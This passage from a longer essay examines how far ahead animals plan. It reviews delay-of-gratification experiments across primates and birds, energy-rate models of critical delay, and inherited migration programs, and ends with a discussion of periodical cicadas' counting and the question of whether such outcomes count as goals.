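The comparison somewhat understates the value of habit, because the habit-following prey could not change course even with the predator in front of it. The simulations did not include prey that had learned a separate response to each position of the predator, and such prey might have survived well without planning. The gain from simulating more states partly answers this objection, since all the planners could react to the predator. But planning carried no penalty in the simulations, and the planners had a perfect map and an accurate model of how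 the predator moved. The study shows where planning would be useful to an animal that could already do it, but not that planning evolved there.

Even so, the same planning program was valuable in one landscape and no better than habit in another, which is a reason to doubt that longer horizons simply follow from greater intelligence. Two equally capable species might differ in how far ahead they plan because their ancestors faced different terrain. Mugan and MacIver note that jumping spiders and cephalopods, the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, have unusually sharp eyes. The spiders are doubtful support, though, because experiments traced the apparent route planning of *Portia*, a jumping spider, to a rule of thumb.

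Habitat cannot fully explain planning either. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan. Planning also requires more computation with each additional step. With four possible moves per step, looking six moves ahead means considering 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, about as many as the best simulated planner could handle. Reaching safety took at least 14 moves, which allows about 268 million sequences. Mugan and MacIver suggest that mammals and birds may have overcome this limit with larger brains and the faster neural processing that comes with warm blood.

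The model also does not cover the apes, which have the longest planning horizons in the field evidence. They travel through dense forest to places they cannot see, such as fig trees, rather than escaping a predator. Van Schaik and colleagues offer a different ecological explanation for planning in orangutans: ripe fruit is scarce and scattered, the best destination keeps changing, and moving a heavy body through the trees uses a lot of energy. They too think that large-brained species had a head start, because those species could already sustain the brain tissue that planning requires.

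## How long will animals wait for a larger reward, and what predicts it?

Field observers have to infer from an animal's movements how far ahead it is looking. Laboratory researchers can more easily measure how long an animal will put off eating to get more food. Psychologists call a decision between a smaller reward now and a larger one later an intertemporal choice, and holding out for the better reward delay of gratification. The waits are measured in seconds, so researchers can compare very different species, and many have treated longer waits as a sign of better planning. If time horizons lengthen with intelligence, more intelligent species should wait longer.

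### From five seconds to two minutes

Most of the comparable figures come from the delay-choice procedure, which the psychologist James Mazur described in 1987. An animal first chooses between, say, two pieces of food and six, both available immediately. Once it reliably takes the six, the experimenter makes it wait for them and lengthens the delay until it switches to the two. The experimenter then adjusts the delay until the animal picks each option equally often, and counts that delay as its waiting time. The animal cannot change its choice during the delay.

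The waiting times below are averages listed in *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026). The brain volumes come from *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice* (Stevens, 2014).

| Species | Waiting time (seconds) | Animals tested | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 4.9 | 7 | – |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Rat | 10.3 | 21 | – |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 | 5 | 7.2 |
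| Black lemur | 14.8 | 1 | 25.4 |
| Red-ruffed lemur | 16.6 | 1 | 31.1 |
| Black-and-white-ruffed lemur | 17.9 | 3 | 32.1 |
| Brown capuchin (two studies) | 21.7 and 81.1 | 12 and 16 | 66.4 |
| Long-tailed macaque (two studies) | 24.3 and 38.8 | 12 and 2 | 64.4 |
| Gorilla | 44.0 | 4 | 501.5 |
| Orangutan | 49.6 | 8 | 379.8 |
| Bonobo | 74.4 | 5 | 344.3 |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 76.0 | 12 | 107.3 |
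| Chimpanzee | 122.6 | 5 | 367.6 |

All the mammals could get three times as much food by waiting. The pigeons waited only five seconds, even though they could get six times as much.

Some of these averages are uncertain. Two of the lemur figures come from one animal each, and the two results for brown capuchins differ almost fourfold, nearly as much as the averages for rats and gorillas. The capuchin studies offered different amounts of food, three pieces against one in one study and six against two in the other, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because in pigeons and rats the amounts make no difference as long as the ratio stays the same.

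### Big brains or big bodies?

Jeffrey Stevens, a psychologist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, used most of these data to test what predicts waiting time in 13 primate species. Larger animals might wait longer because they burn energy more slowly for their weight and live longer. Species with greater cognitive ability might also wait longer. Species that live in larger groups might too, because an animal in a large group often has to hold back. Stevens had no test of general cognitive ability that covered all 13 species, so he used brain size as a substitute.

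Body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range were so closely correlated (r = 0.91 to 0.98) that no analysis of 13 species could separate their effects. Stevens therefore combined them into one score, which captured 96% of their variation. The score correlated strongly with waiting time (r = 0.85) and still predicted it in a phylogenetic regression, which corrects for shared ancestry. Neither relative brain size (r = −0.06) nor group size (r = 0.4) predicted waiting time, although the estimate for group size was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

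This result fits the idea that more intelligent species have longer time horizons, but body size or home range size could explain it equally well. Stevens doubts that lifespan is the cause, because lifespans differ by decades and waiting times by seconds. He suspects metabolism but had no consistent data on it.

Comparisons between species give some reason to doubt that brain size is responsible. Gorillas have the largest brains in the sample, but spider monkeys, with brains about a fifth as large, waited much longer. Marmosets have smaller brains than tamarins but waited nearly twice as long. Rhesus macaques, which Stevens also included, have high general intelligence scores for monkeys, while spider monkeys do not belong to any group known for high scores. Yet the macaques waited only about 19 seconds, a quarter to half as long as the spider monkeys, although the macaque experiments used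 juice and slightly different methods.

Federica Amici and colleagues, who tested the spider monkeys, proposed a social explanation. Spider monkeys and chimpanzees live in groups that keep splitting up and rejoining. An animal in such a group may have to check who is present before it acts, which could favour restraint. Stevens's analysis does not test this idea, because group size does not measure how often a group splits and rejoins.

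### Gum, leaves and fruit

Differences in patience are easier to interpret between closely related species, because they are similar in many other ways. Marmosets wait longer than cotton-top tamarins for a larger reward. Stevens and others have argued that this is because marmosets gnaw holes in bark and wait for sap to ooze out, while tamarins snatch insects. Chimpanzees also wait longer than bonobos in the laboratory, and Stevens makes a similar argument about them. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys more often than bonobos do, and a hunt lasts 21 minutes on average from start to capture.

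These explanations are plausible, but any two species differ in more than one way, so almost any difference in their habits could be used to explain the result. A better test compares several species, chosen in advance so that diet and social life vary independently.

De Petrillo, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, did this with 39 lemurs. Ruffed lemurs eat mostly fruit, which is scattered and ripens at different times, while Coquerel's sifakas eat leaves, which are easier to find. Both live in groups of about five or six. Ring-tailed lemurs and mongoose lemurs both have mixed diets, but ring-tailed lemurs live in groups of about 16 with a dominance hierarchy, and mongoose lemurs live in small groups centred on a pair.

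The lemurs chose between a sixteenth of a grape or peanut immediately and half of one after 15 or 30 seconds. Every group except the sifakas chose the delayed reward more often than chance at both delays. Ruffed lemurs were more patient than sifakas, as expected from their diets. But ring-tailed lemurs were also more patient than mongoose lemurs, which supports a role for social life. Diet explained the results better than social life only when De Petrillo and colleagues added tests of memory, inhibition and learning.

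The lemurs' patience also depended on the size of the reward. In the earlier experiments, ruffed lemurs waited about 17 seconds for three times as much food, but here they still favoured the larger reward at 30 seconds when it was eight times the smaller one. A better offer can therefore lengthen an animal's waiting time without any change in its ability to look ahead.

### When does waiting stop paying?

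An animal that waits longer does not necessarily do better, because it could have spent the time eating something else. Suter and colleagues calculated the delay at which waiting stops being worthwhile. They assumed that animals act as if maximizing their net rate of energy gain, which an animal could do by following a simple rule, without calculating anything.

Suppose that the larger reward contains A₁ joules and takes h₁ seconds to eat, and the smaller one contains A₂ joules and takes h₂ seconds. The animal burns m joules per second while waiting and m(1 + y) while eating, so y is the extra cost of eating. If the larger reward comes after a delay of D seconds and the smaller one comes at once, the net rates of energy gain are:

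larger reward: (A₁ − mD − m(1 + y)h₁) ÷ (D + h₁)

smaller reward: (A₂ − m(1 + y)h₂) ÷ h₂

The critical delay is the value of D that makes the two rates equal. Adding m to both sides removes the energy that the animal would burn anyway:

(A₁ − myh₁) ÷ (D + h₁) = (A₂ − myh₂) ÷ h₂

Now let A be the ratio A₁ ÷ A₂, and let z be myh₂ ÷ A₂, which is the extra energy spent on eating the smaller reward as a fraction of the energy in it. Solving for D gives the critical delay:

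D* = (A·h₂ − h₁) ÷ (1 − z)

For delays shorter than D*, the larger reward gives the higher rate. For longer ones, the smaller reward does.

In the marmoset experiment, the larger reward contained 3,900 joules and took about 18 seconds to eat, while the smaller contained 1,300 joules and took about 8 seconds. A marmoset burns about 0.95 joules per second at rest. Nobody seems to have measured y for marmosets, so Suter and colleagues used the howler monkey value of 0.5. This makes z about 0.003, and D* is (3 × 8 − 18) ÷ 0.997, or about 6 seconds. The marmosets waited 14 seconds, more than twice as long as D*.

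The prediction is also very sensitive to small errors, because it depends on the difference between two larger numbers. If marmosets took 9 seconds to eat the smaller reward instead of 8, D* would rise from 6 to 9 seconds. Suter and colleagues accept that their model cannot explain the waiting times of marmosets and tamarins.

### Does metabolism explain the apes' patience?

Large primates burn more energy in total, and in the model their z can approach 1. Dividing by a small number then makes D* large. Suter and colleagues argue that this could explain why large-brained species wait longer, even if their cognition is no different. Stevens had proposed nearly the opposite, that large animals can wait because each gram of their bodies burns energy slowly.

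To isolate the effect of body mass, Suter and colleagues assumed that every species takes 20 seconds to eat the larger reward and 10 seconds to eat the smaller one. A chimpanzee burns about 58 joules per second at rest. If y is 2, z is 0.89 and the critical delay is about 94 seconds, which is fairly close to the 123 seconds that chimpanzees waited. But if y is 1, z is 0.45 and the critical delay is 18 seconds. The researchers plotted both values of y but had no measurement showing which was right, so the chimpanzee result only weakly supports the model.

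The graph stops at the weight of a chimpanzee, but the formula gives implausible results for heavier apes. With y at 2, z is about 1.1 for an orangutan. Eating the smaller reward would then use more extra energy than the food contained, so the orangutan should wait for the larger reward however long it took. Orangutans actually waited 50 seconds. With y at 1, the formula predicts that a gorilla would wait more than half an hour, but gorillas waited 44 seconds.

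These results depend partly on the assumption that every species received the same food as the marmosets. An ape would probably eat such a small reward in much less than 10 seconds, and apes may well have received bigger pieces. If the chimpanzee's smaller reward contained ten times as much energy, the critical delay would be only 11 seconds even with y at 2, and the effect of body mass would nearly vanish.

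Two experiments give the model some support, but neither directly supports its explanation of species differences. When researchers made rats pull harder on a lever for either reward, the rats chose the larger, later one more often, as expected if effort matters. In the other experiment, researchers added pauses between pieces of food for tamarins and marmosets, so the smaller reward of two pieces gained one pause and the larger reward of six gained five. By the formula, each extra second of pause should shorten the critical delay by about two seconds (5 − 3 × 1). The monkeys did become less willing to wait, but a model that ignored metabolism would predict the same change.

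Suter and colleagues propose scoring animals by how far their actual waiting time is from the critical delay. If y is 2, a black lemur waits about 4 seconds too long and a bonobo about 25 seconds too long, so the lemur would get the better score. That ranking is no more reliable than the assumed value of y. But their objection to treating the longest wait as the best performance is sound whatever the value of y.

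Waiting uses energy, but it also carries other risks. A reward may disappear before the animal can collect it, or a rival or predator may interrupt (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019, *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*). Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, simulated populations evolving towards either a near reward or a more distant one. Natural selection could favour the distant reward if it was much larger and not too far off, but almost never did so when the reward was uncertain. An animal that won't wait in an experiment might therefore be able to foresee the later reward, but have evolved where such rewards were unreliable.

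### Inhibition without a delay

*The evolution of self-control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014), the largest comparison of self-control across species, tested 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks, neither of which measured how long an animal would wait. Absolute brain volume predicted success best, considerably better than brain volume corrected for body mass. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, but species with larger groups did not.

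*The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015) describes the two tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. An animal that searched the old place had failed to stop itself repeating a habit. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to reach into the end of an opaque tube to get food. The experimenter then swapped the tube for a transparent one, and an animal that reached straight for the visible food bumped into the side.

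Neither task offers a better reward for waiting. Both measure inhibition, the ability to hold back an unhelpful movement, and Beran argues that they therefore provide no evidence about the evolution of self-control. Inhibition is probably necessary for waiting, because an animal that cannot resist grabbing food will never find out what it might have gained by waiting. But the tasks do not measure how far ahead an animal is looking, so their link with brain volume is not evidence about time horizons.

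Birds also complicate the link between inhibition and brain volume. Can Kabadayi, Mathias Osvath and two colleagues reported in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) that these birds hold back unhelpful movements about as well as apes do, despite having much smaller brains. Chappell notes in *Bird brains* (2016) that brain size did predict scores among the birds themselves. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* adds that absolute brain size may not be the best predictor across distantly related groups. Macaws and African grey parrots did badly on the cylinder task, but parrots have done well in experiments where they had to wait for a reward.

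### Is strategic self-control unique to monkeys and apes?

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, distinguish stopping a movement from what they call strategic self-control, giving up something now for something better later. They hold that only anthropoid primates (monkeys and apes) have this ability. The idea comes from Richard Passingham and Steven Wise, who linked it to the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that they believe only anthropoids have.

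To test the idea, Dunbar and Shultz reanalyzed MacLean's data and found that only anthropoids beat chance on the A-not-B task. But this task has no delay, and the food moves in full view. The degrees of freedom imply that their tests included only three bird species and one rodent species, far too few to show that birds and rodents lack an ability.

Dunbar and Shultz also classify delay of gratification inconsistently. At the start of the paper they treat it as an example of strategic self-control, but later they describe it as a foraging skill that may be widespread, and they accept that cuttlefish perform well at it. Cuttlefish are therefore a counterexample to the claim that strategic self-control is unique to anthropoids, unless delay of gratification doesn't count as strategic self-control. In that case, the claim has little to do with waiting for food.

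Another difficulty is that marmosets, tamarins and lemurs have no frontal pole, according to Dunbar and Shultz, yet marmosets and lemurs wait about 15 seconds for a larger reward. That is not much less than the lower of the two figures for capuchins.

Dunbar and Shultz argue that self-control evolved for social reasons. An animal in a close-knit group has to stop feeding when its companions want to rest, or it will lose them. Using Stevens's waiting times, they found that patience correlated with group size and the distance a group travels each day, but not with diet or home range. Stevens had found no reliable effect of group size in the same 13 species. The results may differ because Dunbar and Shultz left body mass out of their analysis. Chimpanzees and bonobos have both large groups and large bodies, so either could explain their patience.

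Birds seem to be the clearest exceptions to the claim. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (Brucks, Petelle and colleagues, 2021) collects results from delay-maintenance tasks, in which an animal can give up at any moment and take the worse reward. In one version, the animal holds a piece of food and can later exchange it for something better. Carrion crows waited up to 640 seconds, compared with 600 for long-tailed macaques, 480 for chimpanzees and 160 for capuchins. Ravens and keas (New Zealand parrots) also waited 160 seconds. One African grey parrot that had learned to respond to the word "wait" waited 15 minutes.

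These are the longest waits, not averages, and Brucks and colleagues warn that differences in method make them hard to compare. Waits also depend on the type of reward. Goffin's cockatoos waited up to 80 seconds for better food but only 20 seconds for more of the same food, and three other African greys failed to wait for a growing pile of food. The results are good evidence that some birds can give up food now for something better later, but they do not establish that crows are more patient than chimpanzees.

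### Do patient individuals also learn better?

Comparing individuals within a species avoids much of the confusion between brain size and body size. Suter and colleagues cite two such studies. In a 2018 study of chimpanzees, Michael Beran and William Hopkins found that self-control was related to general intelligence. In a 2021 study by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues, cuttlefish that waited longer did better at reversal learning.

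Chimpanzees and cuttlefish are only distantly related, so finding a similar link in both is some of the best evidence for Levin's claim, at least for delays of seconds or minutes. But reversal learning also requires an animal to stop choosing the option that used to be rewarded. Cuttlefish that are good at holding back might therefore do well at both tasks without looking further ahead. The studies also don't show whether patience helps an animal learn, learning helps it wait, or something else improves both.

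Studies that compare several tasks have not settled which abilities are related. In De Petrillo's lemurs, patience was associated with short-term memory and reversal learning, but not with performance on the A-not-B task. In the seven monkey and ape species that Dunbar and Shultz analysed, patience was associated with performance on the A-not-B task. Because the second analysis included so few species, its result could easily change if researchers tested a few more.

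### Patience depends on the task

Species differences are harder to interpret because an animal that is patient in one task may not be patient in another. Long-tailed macaques waited between 24 and 39 seconds on average in delay-choice experiments, but up to 10 minutes when they could exchange one food for another. Stevens cites a study that gave the same capuchins both kinds of task and found only limited evidence that performance on one predicted performance on the other.

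Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, compared two tasks within the same daily sessions. Four rhesus macaques chose between smaller and larger amounts of juice that arrived after different delays of up to six seconds. Psychologists often describe such choices with a formula in which a reward's value falls as the delay grows:

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

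A larger k means less patience. The monkeys' k values ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. By the same formula, a monkey would wait only about 3 to 5 seconds for three times as much juice.

The other task imitated feeding on a patch of food that is running out. A monkey could stay and get juice after 0.6 seconds, but the amount shrank each time. It could also leave, wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds without juice, and then get the full amount again. Very impatient monkeys should have stayed too long to avoid the delay. All four left much earlier than their k values predicted, close to the time that would have earned them the most juice per second. A monkey's patience in one task on a given day did not predict its patience in the other.

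The monkeys may have seemed impatient because they misunderstood the task. Every trial lasted the same time, because the smaller reward came sooner but was followed by a longer pause. Taking the smaller reward therefore saved no time, and a monkey that understood this would always have chosen the larger one. But animals often seem to ignore pauses that follow a reward.

Suter's model leaves out the pause between trials, which matters just as much. If an animal takes the pause into account and its metabolic energy use is small, a pause of T seconds adds about (A − 1) × T seconds to the critical delay, where A is the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller one. With a reward three times as large and a 30-second pause, like the one De Petrillo and colleagues used with lemurs, the marmosets' critical delay would rise from 6 seconds to 66. Their 14-second wait would then be shorter than the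 critical delay instead of longer.

Delaying both rewards can also make an animal more patient. *Dynamic inconsistency in great apes* (Salas-Morellón, Palacios-Huerta and Call, 2024) found that orangutans, bonobos and gorillas tended to choose impatiently when the smaller reward was available immediately. When the apes had to wait for either reward, they chose more patiently, and their choices differed less between individuals. People do the same when they find it easier to plan to save next month than to save today.

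Blanchard and Hayden's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose k is 0.05 per second, and an ape chooses between one grape now and three grapes in a minute. The single grape is worth 1 and the three are worth 0.75, so the ape takes the single grape. If both options are delayed by another minute, the single grape is worth 0.25 and the three are worth about 0.43, so the ape prefers to wait for the three. The ape can anticipate the later reward equally well in both cases, but an immediate reward is harder to resist. The usual delay-choice procedure therefore measures an animal's response to temptation as well as its ability to take the future into account.

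Experiments with tools lead to the same conclusion. The apes that passed up a grape for a soup hose made a choice that benefited them 70 minutes later, whatever they understood about that outcome. Yet in delay-choice experiments, orangutans wait an average of only 50 seconds.

In 2007, Alexandra Rosati, Jeffrey Stevens and colleagues found that chimpanzees were more willing than human adults to wait for a larger amount of food. People waited more readily for money than for food. A person who can buy a snack after the experiment loses little by taking the smaller portion, so the result is weak evidence that people have shorter time horizons than chimpanzees. Similarly, when a macaque takes the smaller reward sooner than a spider monkey does, that is weak evidence that macaques have shorter time horizons.

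## Can behaviour reach years ahead without any picture of the future?

Laboratory tests of patience last seconds or minutes, and the longest delay in the tool experiments was 17 hours, with ravens. In the wild, animals with much smaller brains than an ape's regularly do things that benefit them far later. Young songbirds leave Europe for wintering grounds in Africa that they have never seen, and some cicadas spend 17 years underground before they breed. If such outcomes count as goals, some insects have among the largest cognitive light cones.

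### Instructions for a first journey

Many young songbirds migrate alone and at night, with no adult to follow. The usual explanation is that they inherit a "clock and compass". *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* (Chernetsov and Utvenko, 2025) presents this as a list of instructions. A bird leaves at a certain age, flies in one direction for a certain number of days, then flies in another direction for a certain number more. By the end it is in roughly the right region, though the instructions contain no description of the destination.

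The best evidence comes from captive birds. Hand-raised garden warblers in circular cages headed in the same sequence of directions as wild ones. Blackcaps from western Germany migrate south-west and those from eastern Austria south-east, and when researchers crossed the two, the offspring chose a direction in between. Crosses also inherit an intermediate duration of migratory restlessness, the activity caged migrants show during the migration season. In willow warblers, two genetic regions largely determine the direction, but hybrids take one parent's route or the other's.

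Day length helps keep the birds on schedule. Stonechat chicks that hatch late in the summer grow up under shorter days and develop faster. For each day hatching is delayed, they become restless 0.9 days younger, so they make up most of the lost time.

The Earth's magnetic field can affect how much fat a bird puts on. Researchers in Sweden exposed young thrush nightingales to magnetic fields like those on the way to northern Egypt, where wild birds need extra fuel to cross the Sahara. Without travelling, these birds gained more weight than others kept in Sweden's normal magnetic field. In a repeat with eight birds in each trial, the effect appeared early in the season but not later, when all the birds fattened heavily. Northern wheatears did the opposite, gaining less fuel when the magnetic field matched those farther along their migration route.

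In October 2022 a bar-tailed godwit about five months old flew from Alaska to Tasmania, at least 13,560 kilometres, in 11 days without landing. Before such a flight, while food is still plentiful, a godwit fattens until fat makes up about half its body mass, and its digestive organs shrink. These changes prepare its body for days without food.

Monarch butterflies take several generations to complete their yearly migration, so the full cycle cannot be a plan in any one butterfly's brain. The monarchs that fly from eastern North America to the mountains of Mexico in autumn cannot remember the place, because their ancestors left it in spring, several generations earlier. Shorter days and cooler weather lead the autumn generation to postpone breeding, and a sun compass that adjusts for the time of day keeps it heading south-west. When researchers moved autumn monarchs about 2,500 kilometres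 west, from Ontario to Alberta, the butterflies kept much the same heading and did not correct for the move.

Inheritance does not explain every migration. *Orientation of native versus translocated juvenile lesser spotted eagles* reports that young eagles setting out from Germany found the usual south-eastern route only if they left while local adults were migrating.

### A yearly clock

Ground squirrels eat heavily in summer, then live on their fat through months of hibernation. From the late 1950s, Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher tested whether the squirrels need seasonal cues, such as shortening days, to time this. They kept golden-mantled ground squirrels at a constant temperature with 12 hours of light every day. The squirrels still fattened, hibernated and became active again, in a cycle somewhat shorter than a year. They therefore have an internal yearly clock, which the seasons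 normally keep accurate. Such clocks do not require much of a brain, since the larva of the varied carpet beetle has one too.

The constant room removed both the signal for fattening and the reason for it. Winter never came and food never ran out, yet the squirrels prepared for winter year after year. An animal that fattened because it expected a shortage might have stopped after several years without one, although it might also have continued as a precaution.

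The squirrels' fattening can adjust to disruption, however. If an experimenter withholds food for a while, a squirrel loses weight, and when the food returns it regains only enough to reach the normal weight for that point in its cycle. Its body corrects deviations from a target weight, which its internal clock changes over the cycle. This is more sophisticated than a simple trigger, but it does not require the squirrel to have any idea of winter.

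### Counting springs underground

The periodical cicadas of the eastern United States live underground as nymphs for 13 or 17 years, sucking sap from tree roots. The adults then emerge within days of one another, mate, lay eggs and die after four to six weeks. They are easy prey, and most survive only because there are too many for predators to eat. Simon, Cooley and colleagues (2022) report in *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas* that cicadas emerging in small numbers or in the wrong year usually die before they can reproduce.

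Karban, Black and Weinbaum (2000), in *How 17-year cicadas keep track of time*, tested whether cicada nymphs count years by the yearly cycles of the trees they feed on. Discover's *Tree-Sucking Clock-Watchers* describes how Karban dug up 15-year-old nymphs of a 17-year species and attached them to the roots of peach trees in a climate-controlled room. By changing the light, he made the trees blossom twice in one year. The cicadas emerged a year early, after 16 years but 17 tree cycles.

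Periodical cicada nymphs probably count years by changes in the sap they feed on, which is briefly richer in amino acids each spring. Researchers don't know how the nymphs store the count, the ecologist Martha Weiss says in Scientific American's *Periodical Cicadas Emerge Every 13 or 17 Years*.

Nymphs grow at very different rates, so a brood can't emerge together just by counting springs. The fast growers must somehow wait for the slow ones. At one site in Connecticut, a researcher dug up about 100 nymphs a year for 17 years and found nymphs in the fourth of their five growth stages over a span of ten years.

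*Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas* (Sota, 2022) proposes that the cicadas time their emergence with a check every four years. At ages 8, 12, 16 and 20, a nymph that has reached a critical weight begins to turn into an adult and emerges the following spring. A nymph that reaches this weight at 13 waits until the next check at 16 and emerges at 17. The 13-year cicadas grow faster, so most of them pass the check at 12. The proposal also explains why many of the cicadas that emerge in the wrong year are exactly four years early or late.

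Sota and colleagues later tested the idea by digging up nymphs aged 11 to 16 from 17-year broods. A nymph's eyes turn from white to red once it is on course to emerge. According to Kyoto University's *Making the weight in four years* (2025), almost all the 16-year-olds had red eyes, as did a small but substantial share of the 12-year-olds. Those red-eyed 12-year-olds were heavier than the rest of their brood. At other ages, nearly all the nymphs had white eyes, even the heavy ones. The researchers sampled different ages from different places and did not follow one group through time. The pattern is still hard to explain by growth alone, though the four-year counter remains hypothetical.

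A cicada nymph that is heavy enough to emerge at 13 years but emerges at 17 delays breeding by four years, and is safer from predators because it emerges among many others. The delay has the same form as choosing a larger, later reward over a smaller, sooner one, and it is far longer than any primate has accepted in a laboratory. But the nymph has never seen a predator or an emergence, and a year counter, a weight threshold and natural selection are enough to explain the delay.

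### Moving the starlings

The Dutch biologist A. C. Perdeck ran the best-known test of whether migrants aim for a place or only follow a heading, publishing his first results in 1958. Each autumn, starlings migrate along the Dutch coast to winter in the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the British Isles. Perdeck caught starlings on the Dutch coast, flew them to Switzerland and released them. He later repeated the experiment with releases in Spain, moving more than 14,000 birds in all. A starling that followed its usual heading from Switzerland would end up in southern France or Spain. It would have to turn north-west to reach its normal wintering grounds.

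Later sightings and recoveries of ringed birds showed that the young starlings had continued west or south-west, while the adults had corrected for the move. *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* (Pot, Visser and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the original records and confirmed this difference. The adults apparently took up to several weeks to settle on their final destination. Among adults from the Swiss releases, the 12 recovered in autumn had gone south-south-west on average (211°), much like ordinary migrants, while the 12 recovered in winter had gone west-north-west (293°).

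Starlings are sociable, so the young birds might have joined local flocks. Pot and colleagues compared them with starlings ringed in Switzerland. The displaced young birds went towards 237° on average, and the Swiss birds that migrated in autumn went towards 215°. This difference alone is not very persuasive, because the young birds' direction also differed by 17° from that of young starlings released in the Netherlands, where the coastline may guide birds. The destinations are better evidence. Swiss starlings regularly crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, and none of the displaced young birds did. In Spain, the displaced young birds travelled south-west, while the few records of local starlings showed no consistent direction, which suggests that the local birds stayed for the winter.

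Critics also object that Perdeck's young starlings had already begun to migrate when he caught them. They had probably been flying with experienced adults and could have learned the heading before he moved them. Pot and colleagues accept that their analysis does not rule this out. The experiment therefore does not prove that starlings inherit their direction, although the work with hand-raised warblers shows that other songbirds do.

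Whether the young starlings inherited or learned their heading matters less for telling represented goals from teleonomic ones than how they used it. They kept following it after it had stopped leading to their usual wintering grounds. The adults changed direction, so some memory of those grounds must have guided them.

Perdeck's later work makes it unlikely that birds fail to correct, as a general rule, because they have a destination in mind but cannot tell that someone has moved them. When he moved young starlings in late winter, they corrected their course on the way back to their breeding grounds, an area they already knew. It seems that young starlings can navigate to a goal but have no remembered wintering place to navigate to on their first autumn journey.

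### When young birds correct their course

The contrast between young and experienced birds is less clear in other species. Chernetsov and Utvenko describe young cuckoos that researchers moved 1,800 kilometres east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia. The cuckoos reached their species' normal route, although they had never flown it. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers also compensated after being displaced more than 1,000 kilometres to the Faroe Islands.

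Chernetsov and Utvenko suggest that such birds inherit a set of beacons, perhaps magnetic ones, that help them recognise where they are along the route. Jørgen Rabøl, a Danish ornithologist, has long made a stronger claim. In *Reconsidering the goal area navigation hypothesis* (2026), he defends the view that young migrants navigate towards a goal area that moves forward as the season advances.

If either idea is right, correcting for displacement does not show that an animal remembers its destination or imagines arriving there. Natural selection could have supplied the target value as well as the heading. A cuckoo might need only a rule for each magnetic condition, such as "here, turn west". Such rules would represent location in a sense, but they could guide the bird one step at a time without any model of the coming winter.

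Experienced birds do not always correct their route after being moved, either. *Experienced migratory songbirds do not display goal-ward orientation after release* describes white-throated sparrows that did not head for their goal after researchers moved them across a continent. It suggests that the sparrows could detect the move but were flexible about when to respond, which would fit the adult starlings' slow correction. In an earlier experiment, researchers moved 507 hooded crows 750 kilometres west during spring migration, and neither young nor adult crows corrected for the move. Crows and their relatives are generally good at solving problems, so this result gives no sign that correcting a route depends on general intelligence. The comparison with starlings is loose, though, because the studies differed in season and method.

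### Signals that stand in for outcomes

In all these cases the behaviour starts long before the outcome that explains why it evolved, so something present must set it off. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, call this a "marker", a physical sign of an object or event that calls for action, as distinct from the object or event itself. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptor for injury. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a torn blood vessel exposes. Markers can also end an action. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach stretches, hours before the food has nourished its tissues. If it kept eating until then, it would badly overeat.

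Because the marker and the event are separate, an animal or a tissue can mistakenly respond to the marker when the event is absent. Platelets meet the same amino acids on a fatty deposit in an artery and form a clot that blocks the artery. Karban's cicadas counted the trees' extra growth cycle as an extra year, and the nightingales fattened for a desert that was more than a thousand kilometres away.

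Hill and colleagues argue that behaviour can be directed at a goal whether or not the organism "has" a goal in any psychological sense. They also argue that markers work the same way whether an organism inherits or learns them. A worm that at first approaches the smell of harmful bacteria can learn to avoid it. Flexible responses to signals therefore don't prove that an organism represents a goal.

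An animal that is fooled by a signal may still have a picture of the future. Someone who packs a winter coat because the calendar shows December is also relying on a signal, and a misprinted calendar would make them pack at the wrong time. Karban's experiment identifies what cicadas count, but a cicada that understood why it was counting would have made the same error.

Experimenters can test whether an animal pictures the future by changing the link between its behaviour and the outcome, and giving it a way to find out. Perdeck moved migrating starlings so that their old heading no longer led to the old place. The adults knew enough to detect this, and they changed course. Experimenters can also make the outcome worthless, as psychologists do when they spoil the food that a rat has learned to get by pressing a lever. Nobody seems to have found a good way to do this for a first migration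 or a cicada's 17-year wait, because the animal has never experienced the outcome and cannot learn that it has lost its value.

It is also easy to exaggerate how rigid instinct is. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for larvae that will hatch later. She leaves each cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a short way during the inspection, she pulls it back to the entrance and inspects again. Philosophers and cognitive scientists like to say that she will do this endlessly, and that an observer once made her repeat it forty times.

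The philosopher Fred Keijzer showed in 2013 that this version leaves out much of the evidence. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, whose observations started the story, also found wasps that took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later observers saw varied behaviour too. These wasps may not have pictured their larvae eating, since an animal can stop repeating an action just because its response to a signal weakens. The usual story is still poor evidence that the wasp is a machine, and a test of representation should not rest on an anecdote about a few individuals.

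### Do these outcomes count as goals?

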